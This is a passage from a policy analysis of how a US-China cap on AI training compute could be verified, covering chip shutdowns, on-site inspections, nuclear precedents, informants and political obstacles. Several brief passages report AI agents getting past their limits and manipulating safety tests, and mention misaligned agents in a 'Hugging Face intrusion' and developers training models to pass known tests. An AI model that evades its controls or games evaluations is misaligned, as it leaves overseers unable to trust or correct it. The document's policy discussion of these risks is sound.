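The cost of switching chips off is the loss of their permitted work. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years loses about $500 in value every month, whether or not it is running. Keeping 1,000 of them off would waste $500,000 a month, and keeping 100,000 off would waste $50 million. For all the AI chips in the world, the figure would be around $10 billion a month. Owners would save perhaps $60 per chip each month on electricity, but they would lose the income from their customers, which should normally exceed the chips' loss in value. The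 United States would bear more of the total cost than China because it has more chips.

A milder option is to let the chips run but slow the connections between groups of them. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such limits. Large training runs exchange far more data between groups of chips than inference does, so a well-chosen limit could hold back training while still letting a site serve customers. The limit would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less communication.

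The two governments could also speed up the rest of the system by keeping chips shut down until their owners install approved monitoring equipment. Each month of delay would then cost an owner at least $500 per chip.

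## Inspectors, insiders and the protection of secrets

Power meters and network taps cannot detect power or fibre cables that bypass them, so people from the other side have to inspect sites in person. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, expects in its *Summary* that inspectors could start counting chips, examining them for tampering and setting up cameras almost immediately, because this needs no new technology. But the host government would have to agree to let a rival's engineers into buildings that hold some of its companies' most valuable secrets.

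### From notice to report

No government has inspected another's AI data centres under an agreement, so the closest model is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's missiles and bombers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how such methods could apply to AI chips. The table applies ideas from Baker and from Harack and colleagues to an imagined American visit to a Chinese site that has declared 10,000 H100s.

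| Stage | What the inspectors do | How the host protects its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Name the site 24 hours ahead | Assigns escorts and warns customers |
| **Arrival** | Hand over their instruments | Searches them for hidden recorders, or lends its own |
| **Exits** | Watch the doors and check departing vehicles | Covers any cargo too small to contain a server |
| **Rooms** | Compare the building with its declared floor plan | Turns off screens and covers unrelated equipment |
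| **Count** | Count servers and chips | Keeps visitors away from keyboards |
| **Sample** | Choose chips at random and test their identity | Disconnects those servers from the site's network first |
| **Departure** | Seal servers and check the cameras | Allows no live video feed |
| **Report** | State whether the site matches its declaration | Checks the text for secrets before it goes to Washington |

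A crew with a few trucks could move the 125 servers that hold 1,000 H100s within the 24-hour notice period. A cheating operator could use that time to borrow chips from another site or remove undeclared ones. The agreement would have to forbid transfers from the moment of notice, and cameras at the doors would show whether the operator had complied. Shorter notice would also help. IAEA inspectors can enter declared sites on two hours' notice in countries that accept the agency's stricter rules.

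The sample can be small, because the arithmetic is the same as for replays. If the operator has moved 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips to a secret location, 29 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the same number is missing from a site with 100,000 chips, it takes about 300 tests. To be cautious, Baker assumes that examining one chip stops 100 from working for a day. At $500 in lost value per idle chip each month, as before, 29 tests would cost the owner about $48,000 and 300 tests about $500,000.

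Seals are harder to use in a data centre than in a nuclear store. A drum of uranium can stay closed for years, but computers need frequent repairs. If 3% of chips fail each year, technicians at a site with 10,000 chips would replace about six a week and break a seal each time. They could do this in front of a camera and keep the broken chips for the inspectors' next visit.

At a site ten times larger, it might be simpler for inspectors to live nearby. American and Soviet teams of 30 once lived outside missile factories in each other's countries and checked everything leaving the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The later New START treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

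### What a rival could learn

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. The tradeoff is worst when inspectors see more than the rule requires and the information is sensitive and not already known to the rival's spies. They are fairly optimistic about data centres, because an inspector walking between the racks sees the building, the hardware and its connections, but not the models or data.

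But the hardware can be secret too. A competitor could learn from how a company connects 100,000 chips, and American export control officials would like to know how many Nvidia chips a Chinese site contains. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, but the Pentagon already buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so a commercial operator may have military secrets to protect.

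Information that is harmless in peacetime can become dangerous in a war. New START required Russia to report where its heavy bombers were. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the final reason Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 was that it had to report these locations while Ukraine was attacking its airbases, apparently with American intelligence. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring those would give away little. A government would be more reluctant to reveal a small site that its armed forces depended on in a war.

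A refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret because a state protecting other secrets looks much the same from outside as one hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

### Covers, lights and a shared data centre

Arms control negotiators dealt with part of this conflict through managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but hides anything the rule does not cover. For warhead counts under New START, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the shapes underneath without seeing the design.

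Other checks need a measurement that would reveal secrets. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA engineers worked on a way to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium. The radiation readings could have revealed details of the weapon, so the detector sent them to a computer inside a sealed box. The computer compared them with agreed limits and turned on a green or red light. The engineers built prototypes, but no treaty has used them. Each government would have had to trust that the box contained neither a hidden transmitter nor a way to fake a green light.

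In a data centre, blank screens and locked keyboards can serve the same purpose as the soft cover. A replay that reports only "matches" or "does not match" is the equivalent of the light. It could run in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, where guards from both sides would control the building and nothing could enter or leave unless both governments agreed. Each government might also keep the right to erase or destroy the memory if someone attacked the site.

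China might bring a model to this centre and the United States a set of safety tests. Both need protection. Chinese developers who knew the tests, for example, could train the model to pass them. The tests would be at greater risk in China and the model at greater risk in the United States, so Harack and colleagues prefer to put the centre in a third country. They doubt that hosting it would give that country much power, especially if several countries had such centres.

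They also consider moving ordinary AI work to neutral data centres. If the United States and China gradually placed more of their chips there, a government that left the agreement would lose access to them, which would give each side a reason to stay. But a government that considered the chips vital to its defence would be unlikely to risk losing them. A data centre holding both countries' best models would also be a major target for intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that even a centre used only for verification faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

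Software may not settle every dispute, so a human assessor might have to read the code or data inside the centre and report only whether it is compliant. The assessor would remember what they had read, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies, or even live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most cases.

Since 2010, the Chinese company Huawei has let British-approved engineers examine its source code at a secure centre in England. They found serious flaws, but for years they could not confirm that the software in British networks had been built from the code they had read. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks anyway, after American sanctions disrupted the company's chip supply. The case shows that a company can accept inspection of valuable code, but that inspection does not protect the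 company from a political decision.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both countries used all 18 in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, about five a day.

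New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so they took place during only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, the United States had not replied to Russia's offer to keep to the limits informally (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

A quota of 18 would be far too low for the example cap. If China declared 100 large data centres and an operator cheated at one of them all year, the chance of a visit to that site would be 18%, below the one third needed for deterrence in the payoff example. If the violation lasted only a month, long enough for 1,000 chips to reach the cap, the chance would fall to 1.5%. Seals and cameras would have to monitor the sites between visits, or inspectors would have to come much more often.

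More inspections would be affordable. Monthly inspections of 100 sites in each country would total 2,400 a year, compared with about 2,900 that the IAEA carried out in each of 2019 and 2020. Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, or roughly $50,000 per inspection.

The IAEA has a good record at declared sites. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the agency's standard safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and Iraq nearly obtained a weapon, partly by working in buildings next to those inspectors visited. The IAEA then gained wider rights of access in many countries. Baker knows of no major failure since, but only Iran is known to have seriously tested the stronger system.

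The table draws on Baker's comparison, with judgements in the last column.

| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for AI chips | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts of nuclear material** | Chip registry | Yes, and fewer companies make the chips |
| **Random samples** | Tests of randomly chosen chips | Yes |
| **Declared locations** | List of data centres | Mostly, since Washington and Moscow even declared missile bases |
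| **Seals and cameras** | The same | Partly, because of frequent repairs |
| **Swabs that pick up traces of uranium** | None | No, because computing leaves no such traces |
| **Measuring how enriched uranium is** | Finding out what chips compute | No, because nuclear inspectors never had to check software |

Baker concludes that governments have already managed most of these difficulties in the nuclear case, and could do so for AI if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips and governments start with a limited system that they can expand. The IAEA expanded in this way, beginning with research reactors and later covering all declared nuclear facilities.

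The conclusion applies to very large training projects. In one calculation, a violation requires at least 10,000 of a future world total of 2.5 billion chips, and inspectors have to examine up to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Enforcing the example cap would take almost as many examinations, even with far fewer chips in the world. To find 1,000 missing from 20 million with the same probability, inspectors would have to test 46,000 every month, or about 550,000 a year. That is more than three times the number of items and seals that Baker estimates the IAEA checks. Inspection on this scale is still possible, but governments accepted nuclear inspections after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and many of the dangers of AI remain more speculative.

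### American and Chinese precedents

Washington and Beijing have never inspected each other's weapons under a bilateral treaty. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into three-way nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that Beijing has refused to take part while it expands its arsenal. American and Chinese officials would therefore start without the decades of practice that American and Russian officials had.

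China admits international inspectors. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state it has no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, but since 1989 it has offered the agency a list of civilian nuclear sites to choose from. It also accepts inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Beijing might accept an international team more readily than an American one, but the nuclear offer is a weak precedent for a compute cap because China decides which sites go on the list.

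American and Chinese nuclear scientists have also worked together. They began visiting each other's laboratories in the 1980s. In 1994 the three main American weapons laboratories started an exchange on arms control with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Americans shared what they knew about tracking nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements.

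Visitors sometimes learned more than their hosts probably intended. China let Americans from a weapons laboratory and the Energy Department see nearly all its nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that their observations of the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A Chinese official could reasonably expect American engineers to notice just as much in a data centre.

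The exchange ended after Americans accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that China had stolen secrets of seven American warheads, including the W88. China denied any theft, and outside experts and some committee members questioned the findings, according to the Arms Control Association. The FBI also investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but the espionage case collapsed and Lee left jail in 2000.

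Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, objected that the exchange had worked under elaborate security controls from the start and was only beginning to produce results when the government suspended it. He worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories involved, so he had an interest in defending the exchange. Even if the controls were as good as he claimed, they did not prevent the suspension.

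*Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes how the two countries later resumed narrower work on protecting nuclear and radioactive material. But exchanges between the laboratories were still a sensitive subject in 2014, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

Joint tests of AI monitoring equipment could end the same way, since one arrest for spying might stop them. Using old chips and published designs would leave fewer secrets to steal, but the engineers would still need political protection at home if someone accused them.

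### People who know

An employee can reveal a secret project that no inspector has found. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. About 40 people must know for the chance to reach the one third that deters cheating in the payoff example. These figures assume people decide independently. A government that chooses loyal staff and threatens them all with the same punishment can make the real chance much lower.

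Interviews let inspectors question employees who have not come forward themselves. IAEA inspectors have wide authority under the stricter rules to question people who work in nuclear programmes. Inspectors at an AI company could choose names at random from its staff list and ask each person similar questions in private. If they spoke to 50 people, the company would find it harder to tell which one had given something away. But Harack and colleagues point out that the host could keep witnesses of a violation away from inspectors.

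Private interviews are hard to arrange in a country where people fear the state. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists abroad and to bring their families out with them. Many scientists refused to speak in Baghdad without an official or a tape recorder in the room, and no interviews abroad took place before the war began in March 2003.

A Chinese engineer would have similar reasons to stay silent. Giving state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty in China. Since 2017, Beijing's city authorities have also offered up to 500,000 yuan for information about spies, so a colleague might earn a reward for reporting the informant. In the United States, journalists would probably hear about a secret project at an ordinary company. But employees of a classified government programme would commit a serious crime by telling a Chinese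 inspector about it, although they can take complaints to Congress or an inspector general.

Both countries would have to change their laws so that staff could report suspected violations to the inspectors without committing a crime. Baker and colleagues propose narrow reporting programmes with no public disclosure, so that an employee could report an undeclared training run without publishing the model or the company's other secrets. They consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work against a determined state. Better lie detectors might help in interviews, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

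A legal right to report offers little protection if the government that granted it is breaking the agreement. Informants would need a way to send messages that their employer could not trace, and perhaps a promise of asylum for themselves and their families. Leaving the country may not protect them either. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Rome.

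Money could persuade some insiders to accept the danger of informing, but rewards and asylum also attract people who invent stories. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, known as Curveball, made up the mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors should therefore pay only for details they can check, such as the address of a building or the serial numbers of its chips.

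## Why each government hesitates

Inspectors can enter a Chinese or American data centre only after both governments decide that the benefits of an agreement outweigh its drawbacks. The texts they published in September 2026 contain no limit on AI development, and their leaders' statements since the summer help explain why.

### America's lead

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On September 14, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also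 said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

In Shenzhen two months later, Trump saw a need for "joint guardrails" with China, yet told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he was objecting to global rules that could constrain AI. That objection leaves room for a narrow deal between the two presidents, but the deal has little content so far. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

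The administration has gone further than Trump's posts suggest. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the administration's review of models before release as "voluntary" in name only. In November, Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps like Anthropic's, which include giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. American negotiators could therefore offer to compare tests and evaluators without reversing existing policy, but accepting a cap on training would reverse it.

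Trump's main argument against regulation is that it would help China overtake the United States. This argument is weak against modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that third-party safety audits and location checks for chips would add perhaps 1% to current costs, which is tiny compared with the American advantage in compute. The argument is much stronger against a pause, so most people who want one ask for a treaty that China would also sign.

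Many in Washington doubt that China would keep such a treaty. In September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denied it, and the agreement did not provide for inspections that could have settled the matter.

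### Slowing down without falling behind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) has become the best-known case for slowing AI development, a view that both governments find awkward. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI systems are doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because the Hugging Face intrusion showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

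The same essay warns that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. It argues that Washington should not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei (2026), in the November sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

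The reasoning behind this combination is that a lead gives companies time for safety work. An American company twelve months ahead can spend six months on extra safety work and still be first, while a company level with its rival risks losing first place with any delay. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei argued that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would restrain either of them. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic accordingly aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months and expects it to help in safety talks with Beijing. Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that, of the factors the United States can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important one that could let China close the gap.

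Critics reply that China will respond to this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop alone, but asks how Beijing would react if Washington gained an overwhelming advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* describes the problem as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke a response. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith.

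The case for a lead in AI is persuasive to a company or government deciding alone how much risk to take. It is much less useful as the basis of an agreement, because China would have to help protect the American lead. A larger lead might convince Beijing that racing is hopeless, or just as easily that the talks are a way of keeping it behind.

Other company leaders are divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree with Amodei about pacing, according to the German Marshall Fund. Trump has also consulted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell more chips to China (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). All of them have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Wagman thinks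 it was reasonable to suspect that leading companies wanted a slowdown for competitive reasons, but finds that suspicion harder to justify after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Beijing's fear of second place

On September 14, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The essay tied a slowdown to restrictions on China, so Guo's reply does not show how Beijing would answer a proposal that treated both countries alike, though some people take it as a rejection of any slowdown.

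Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. They quote George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who says China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what safety cooperation would even look like if the United States wanted China's help while restricting its access to the chips for advanced AI. To a Chinese official, the cap in the example agreement could look like another export control that Chinese inspectors would help enforce at home.

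China also has reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Verification could show Beijing that American companies were complying with an AI agreement, but not that the next president would stay in it.

Xi talks more about safety than Trump does. He urged AI safeguards at the White House in September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, and in Shenzhen he asked the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control. But a country can endorse human control and still build ever more powerful models. That goal also suits a Communist Party that does not tolerate rival sources of power. The head of the Ministry of State Security gave a more practical sign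 of concern in an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

### The argument among Chinese experts

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and about how much the country should give up to prevent one. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who signed the "red lines" in Beijing, have raised similar concerns. But Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said in 2023 that failing to develop AI would be the greatest threat to security.

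Others accept the danger but prefer a different remedy. In a debate in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued that publishing models lets more people find and correct their faults. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worried that it also lets criminals misuse them. Fu's position fits China's commercial strategy, since Chinese companies are trying to win users worldwide with cheap open models.

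China's debate over AI risk has moved closer to policy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. The German Marshall Fund now lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model, among those that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in recent months. Still, a Chinese expert who takes extreme risks seriously may oppose a treaty that would keep China in second place. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing, a statement that supports talks but does not address limits.

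### Chips, copied models and supply chains

The two governments also disagree about AI issues that have little to do with safety. Some of these disputes could prevent an agreement, and others could be negotiated as part of it.

Chip export controls are the most serious obstacle to an agreement. They have not stopped the two governments from reaching small understandings, such as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which came three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access. But a cap on training would be harder to agree on, because China would be giving up something valuable while the controls continued to hold it back.

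Washington has shown that its export controls are negotiable. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists technology restrictions among the questions that the September truce left for the next round of trade talks. Under a safety agreement, the United States could sell chips only to declared Chinese sites with monitoring equipment. A sale of 100,000 H100s would add about 9% to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China, and American inspectors could check what those chips were doing, which they cannot do with smuggled chips. However, Congress is moving toward stricter controls, and people who want to preserve the American lead would see the sale as helping China catch up.

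The dispute over copied models concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In September, the FBI and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying models. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States was seeking a monopoly.

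This dispute makes the talks more hostile but need not block an agreement. The two governments could promise that neither country's developers would train on the other's models without permission, and Beijing would not have to admit anything. In return, Washington could hold back sanctions on the six companies. American companies could check part of the promise without inspectors in China, because the questions arrive at their own servers. A determined copier could still send them through accounts in other countries. Chen expects distillation to come up at later meetings, once the two sides trust each other more. A cap on training might make the governments address it earlier, because a developer who copies a strong model can approach its abilities with far less compute than the original needed.

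Distillation also affects whether the United States needs China's agreement at all. *America First* asks whether Washington could slow down alone, on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy, which could make a delay of a few months fairly safe. But that dependence is a poor basis for a long delay, because Chinese companies also do their own research and were on average only seven months behind before any slowdown.

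The third dispute is over who may take part in the supply chain. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea and other countries to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment, and it reached a further supply-chain pact with its partners in November 2026. Such pacts would be hard to give up in negotiations with China, because Washington cannot cancel other countries' commitments. But they do not prevent a safety agreement and might help with one, since a chip registry would need records from several of the same countries. China can also apply pressure through its rare earth exports, which American officials said in September were falling short of what Beijing had promised. Each country therefore depends on supplies the other can interrupt, and Lee observes that both want to escape that dependence.

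### The leader and the follower

Even if these disputes were settled, each government would still have reason to refuse a deal. China has reason to refuse a freeze at current levels, because the United States would stay ahead, and Washington has reason to refuse parity, because it would lose that lead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler considers a deal that leaves China with lower capabilities very unlikely, because China was behind in almost everything in 1990 and has since reached the frontier in many fields. Its leaders have little reason to think that they must settle for second place now.

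The example cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would set the same limit for both countries, but it would work much like a freeze because developers in both have already trained models with more compute than that. If they could keep using those models, the American ones would remain the best, and no Chinese company could train a better one.

The objection is weaker the more dangerous a government thinks the race is. Suppose Beijing believes it has a 30% chance of overtaking the United States and values that at 10. By accepting a freeze, it would lose an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for China, a freeze is worth accepting when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 percentage points. Suppose Washington believes it has a 70% chance of staying ahead, also worth 10. It would lose an expected 7 by accepting equality, so if a catastrophe would also mean a loss of 100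 for the United States, it would want a reduction of more than 7 points.

Optimism about winning makes a deal harder. If Beijing also put its chance of winning at 70%, it would expect to lose 7 from a freeze instead of 3. The two estimates could not both be right, but each government might believe its own. And a president who thinks the danger is a hoax will expect a limit to reduce it by almost nothing, so no limit that requires a sacrifice will look worthwhile. The conflict between leader and follower therefore doesn't rule out a deal. It weakens as both governments become convinced of the same danger, but in late 2026 their leaders' statements did not show that they were.

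### Deals that avoid the choice

Several proposals try to get around the problem. The table compares what each would cost the two countries; the entries are judgements.

| Proposal | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeze at present levels** | Further progress | Further progress and the chance to catch up |
| **Equal ceiling at China's level** | Its lead, at once | Further progress |
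| **Equal ceiling above America's level** | Its lead, later | The chance to overtake |
| **Limits triggered by warning signs** | Probably slows first | Depends on whether it must slow at the same time |
| **Cooperation on shared dangers** | Some secrecy about tests and incidents | The same, and perhaps some freedom to publish models |

An equal ceiling set above present levels would delay the point at which the United States loses its lead. Suppose the ceiling is what American models will be able to do in a year, and China stays seven months behind. The United States would keep its full lead for twelve months, and China would draw level after nineteen. Even then, the United States would have far more chips to run its models on and could pull ahead again quickly if the agreement collapsed. This should make the ceiling easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The ceiling also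 has to lie below the point at which models become dangerous, and anyone who thinks current models are already close to that point will not consider a higher ceiling safe.

Under Wagman's proposal, the warning signs that would trigger limits include AI systems doing more of the research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, unusual growth in chip use, and development methods that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing. The two governments would only have to agree that neither wants to lose control of its systems or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe, and could still disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI.

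An agreement to slow down when warning signs appear is easier to sign than a fixed cap, but the leader-follower problem returns once a sign appears. American developers would probably reach most of the warning levels first. If they then had to slow to half speed while Chinese developers continued as before, China would reach the same level seven months later and would by then have halved the gap. If both had to slow down as soon as either reached the level, the United States would keep its lead, and China would be slowed down because of a danger that had appeared in an American laboratory. A possible compromise is a joint slowdown with a fixed end date, during which the leader shares what it learns about the danger. China would still be behind at the end, but not permanently, and it would be better prepared when its own models reached that level.

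Another proposal, from a LawAI commentary, is for the two countries to jointly establish and run the world's best AI research laboratory, so that both would get the most powerful systems at the same time. That would answer the objection about rank. But American companies would have to share much of the knowledge that keeps them ahead, and each government would still need to check that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory.

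Cooperation on terrorism, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI looks the most promising, because it would barely affect which country is ahead. Neither country falls behind if both keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create room for cooperation simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

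Even narrow rules can affect the two countries unequally. The surest way to keep a dangerous model from terrorists is not to publish it, and a ban on publishing would hurt China's open-model companies most. The difference may shrink, since Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to compete with China. Both governments want to stop cyberattacks by criminals and runaway agents, but they also want their own intelligence agencies to keep their hacking abilities. They could therefore agree more easily to protect hospitals or banks from AI agents than to limit hacking in general.

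Loss of control causes the fewest conflicts of this kind, because an agent that escapes its developers serves neither government. Engineers from both countries could compare how the OpenAI agents and Kimi K3 got past their limits, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and neither side would have to stop training anything. If the engineers reached similar conclusions about the danger, their leaders would have a better estimate of what a stricter agreement might be worth.

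## Handling suspected violations and bringing in other countries

Suppose the two governments have signed the example agreement. In September, an informant tells American officials that in June trucks delivered about 125 servers, enough to hold 1,000 H100s, to a furniture warehouse in western China. The warehouse now uses 1 MW day and night. Neither clue proves a violation, since the owner could be mining cryptocurrency. Without a procedure for such cases, the United States could only ignore the clues or abandon the agreement.

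The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains such a procedure, and the table applies it to the warehouse. Where the draft sets no deadline, the number of days is an assumption.

| Step | What happens | Deadline in the draft | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private query** | Washington asks about the warehouse and Beijing explains | 5 days | 5 |
| **Decision to inspect** | The Executive Council weighs the evidence | None | 2 |
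| **Access** | Beijing lets inspectors in | 24 hours | 1 |
| **Inspection** | Inspectors look for servers and test any chips | None | 3 |
| **Finding and response** | The Council decides whether China broke the rules and what to do | None | 5 |

The deadlines are short by arms control standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first explanation. But the Council's two decisions have no deadline, and China could block either one because both need American and Chinese agreement.

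### What a standing commission can settle

The United States could send its query through the incident channel, but officials would then need a forum to discuss the answer. The United States and the Soviet Union had one in the Standing Consultative Commission, created under the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Its delegations met at least twice a year in Geneva and kept their proceedings secret, so a government could correct a mistake without admitting it in public.

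The commission handled misunderstandings well. In 1973 American officials asked about new silos that satellites had spotted in Soviet missile fields. The Soviets said the silos were for launch crews, and later evidence supported this. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos from satellites during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

It did much worse with a deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking spacecraft. The Soviet government didn't admit the violation until October 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished. A six-year delay under an AI agreement could do more harm, because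 1,000 H100s could reach the example cap more than seventy times in that period.

An American-Chinese commission could settle many routine questions, such as how to count computation done in a new number format or whether a repair explains a broken seal. It would also keep small disputes from reaching the two presidents. The current AI dialogue could become this commission, but its officials would need a mandate to interpret an agreement as well as exchange views.

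### Inspections on demand

If Beijing's explanation did not convince Washington, the next step would be to inspect the warehouse. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused government can't stop it alone. Inspectors should be inside the site about five days after the host learns they are coming.

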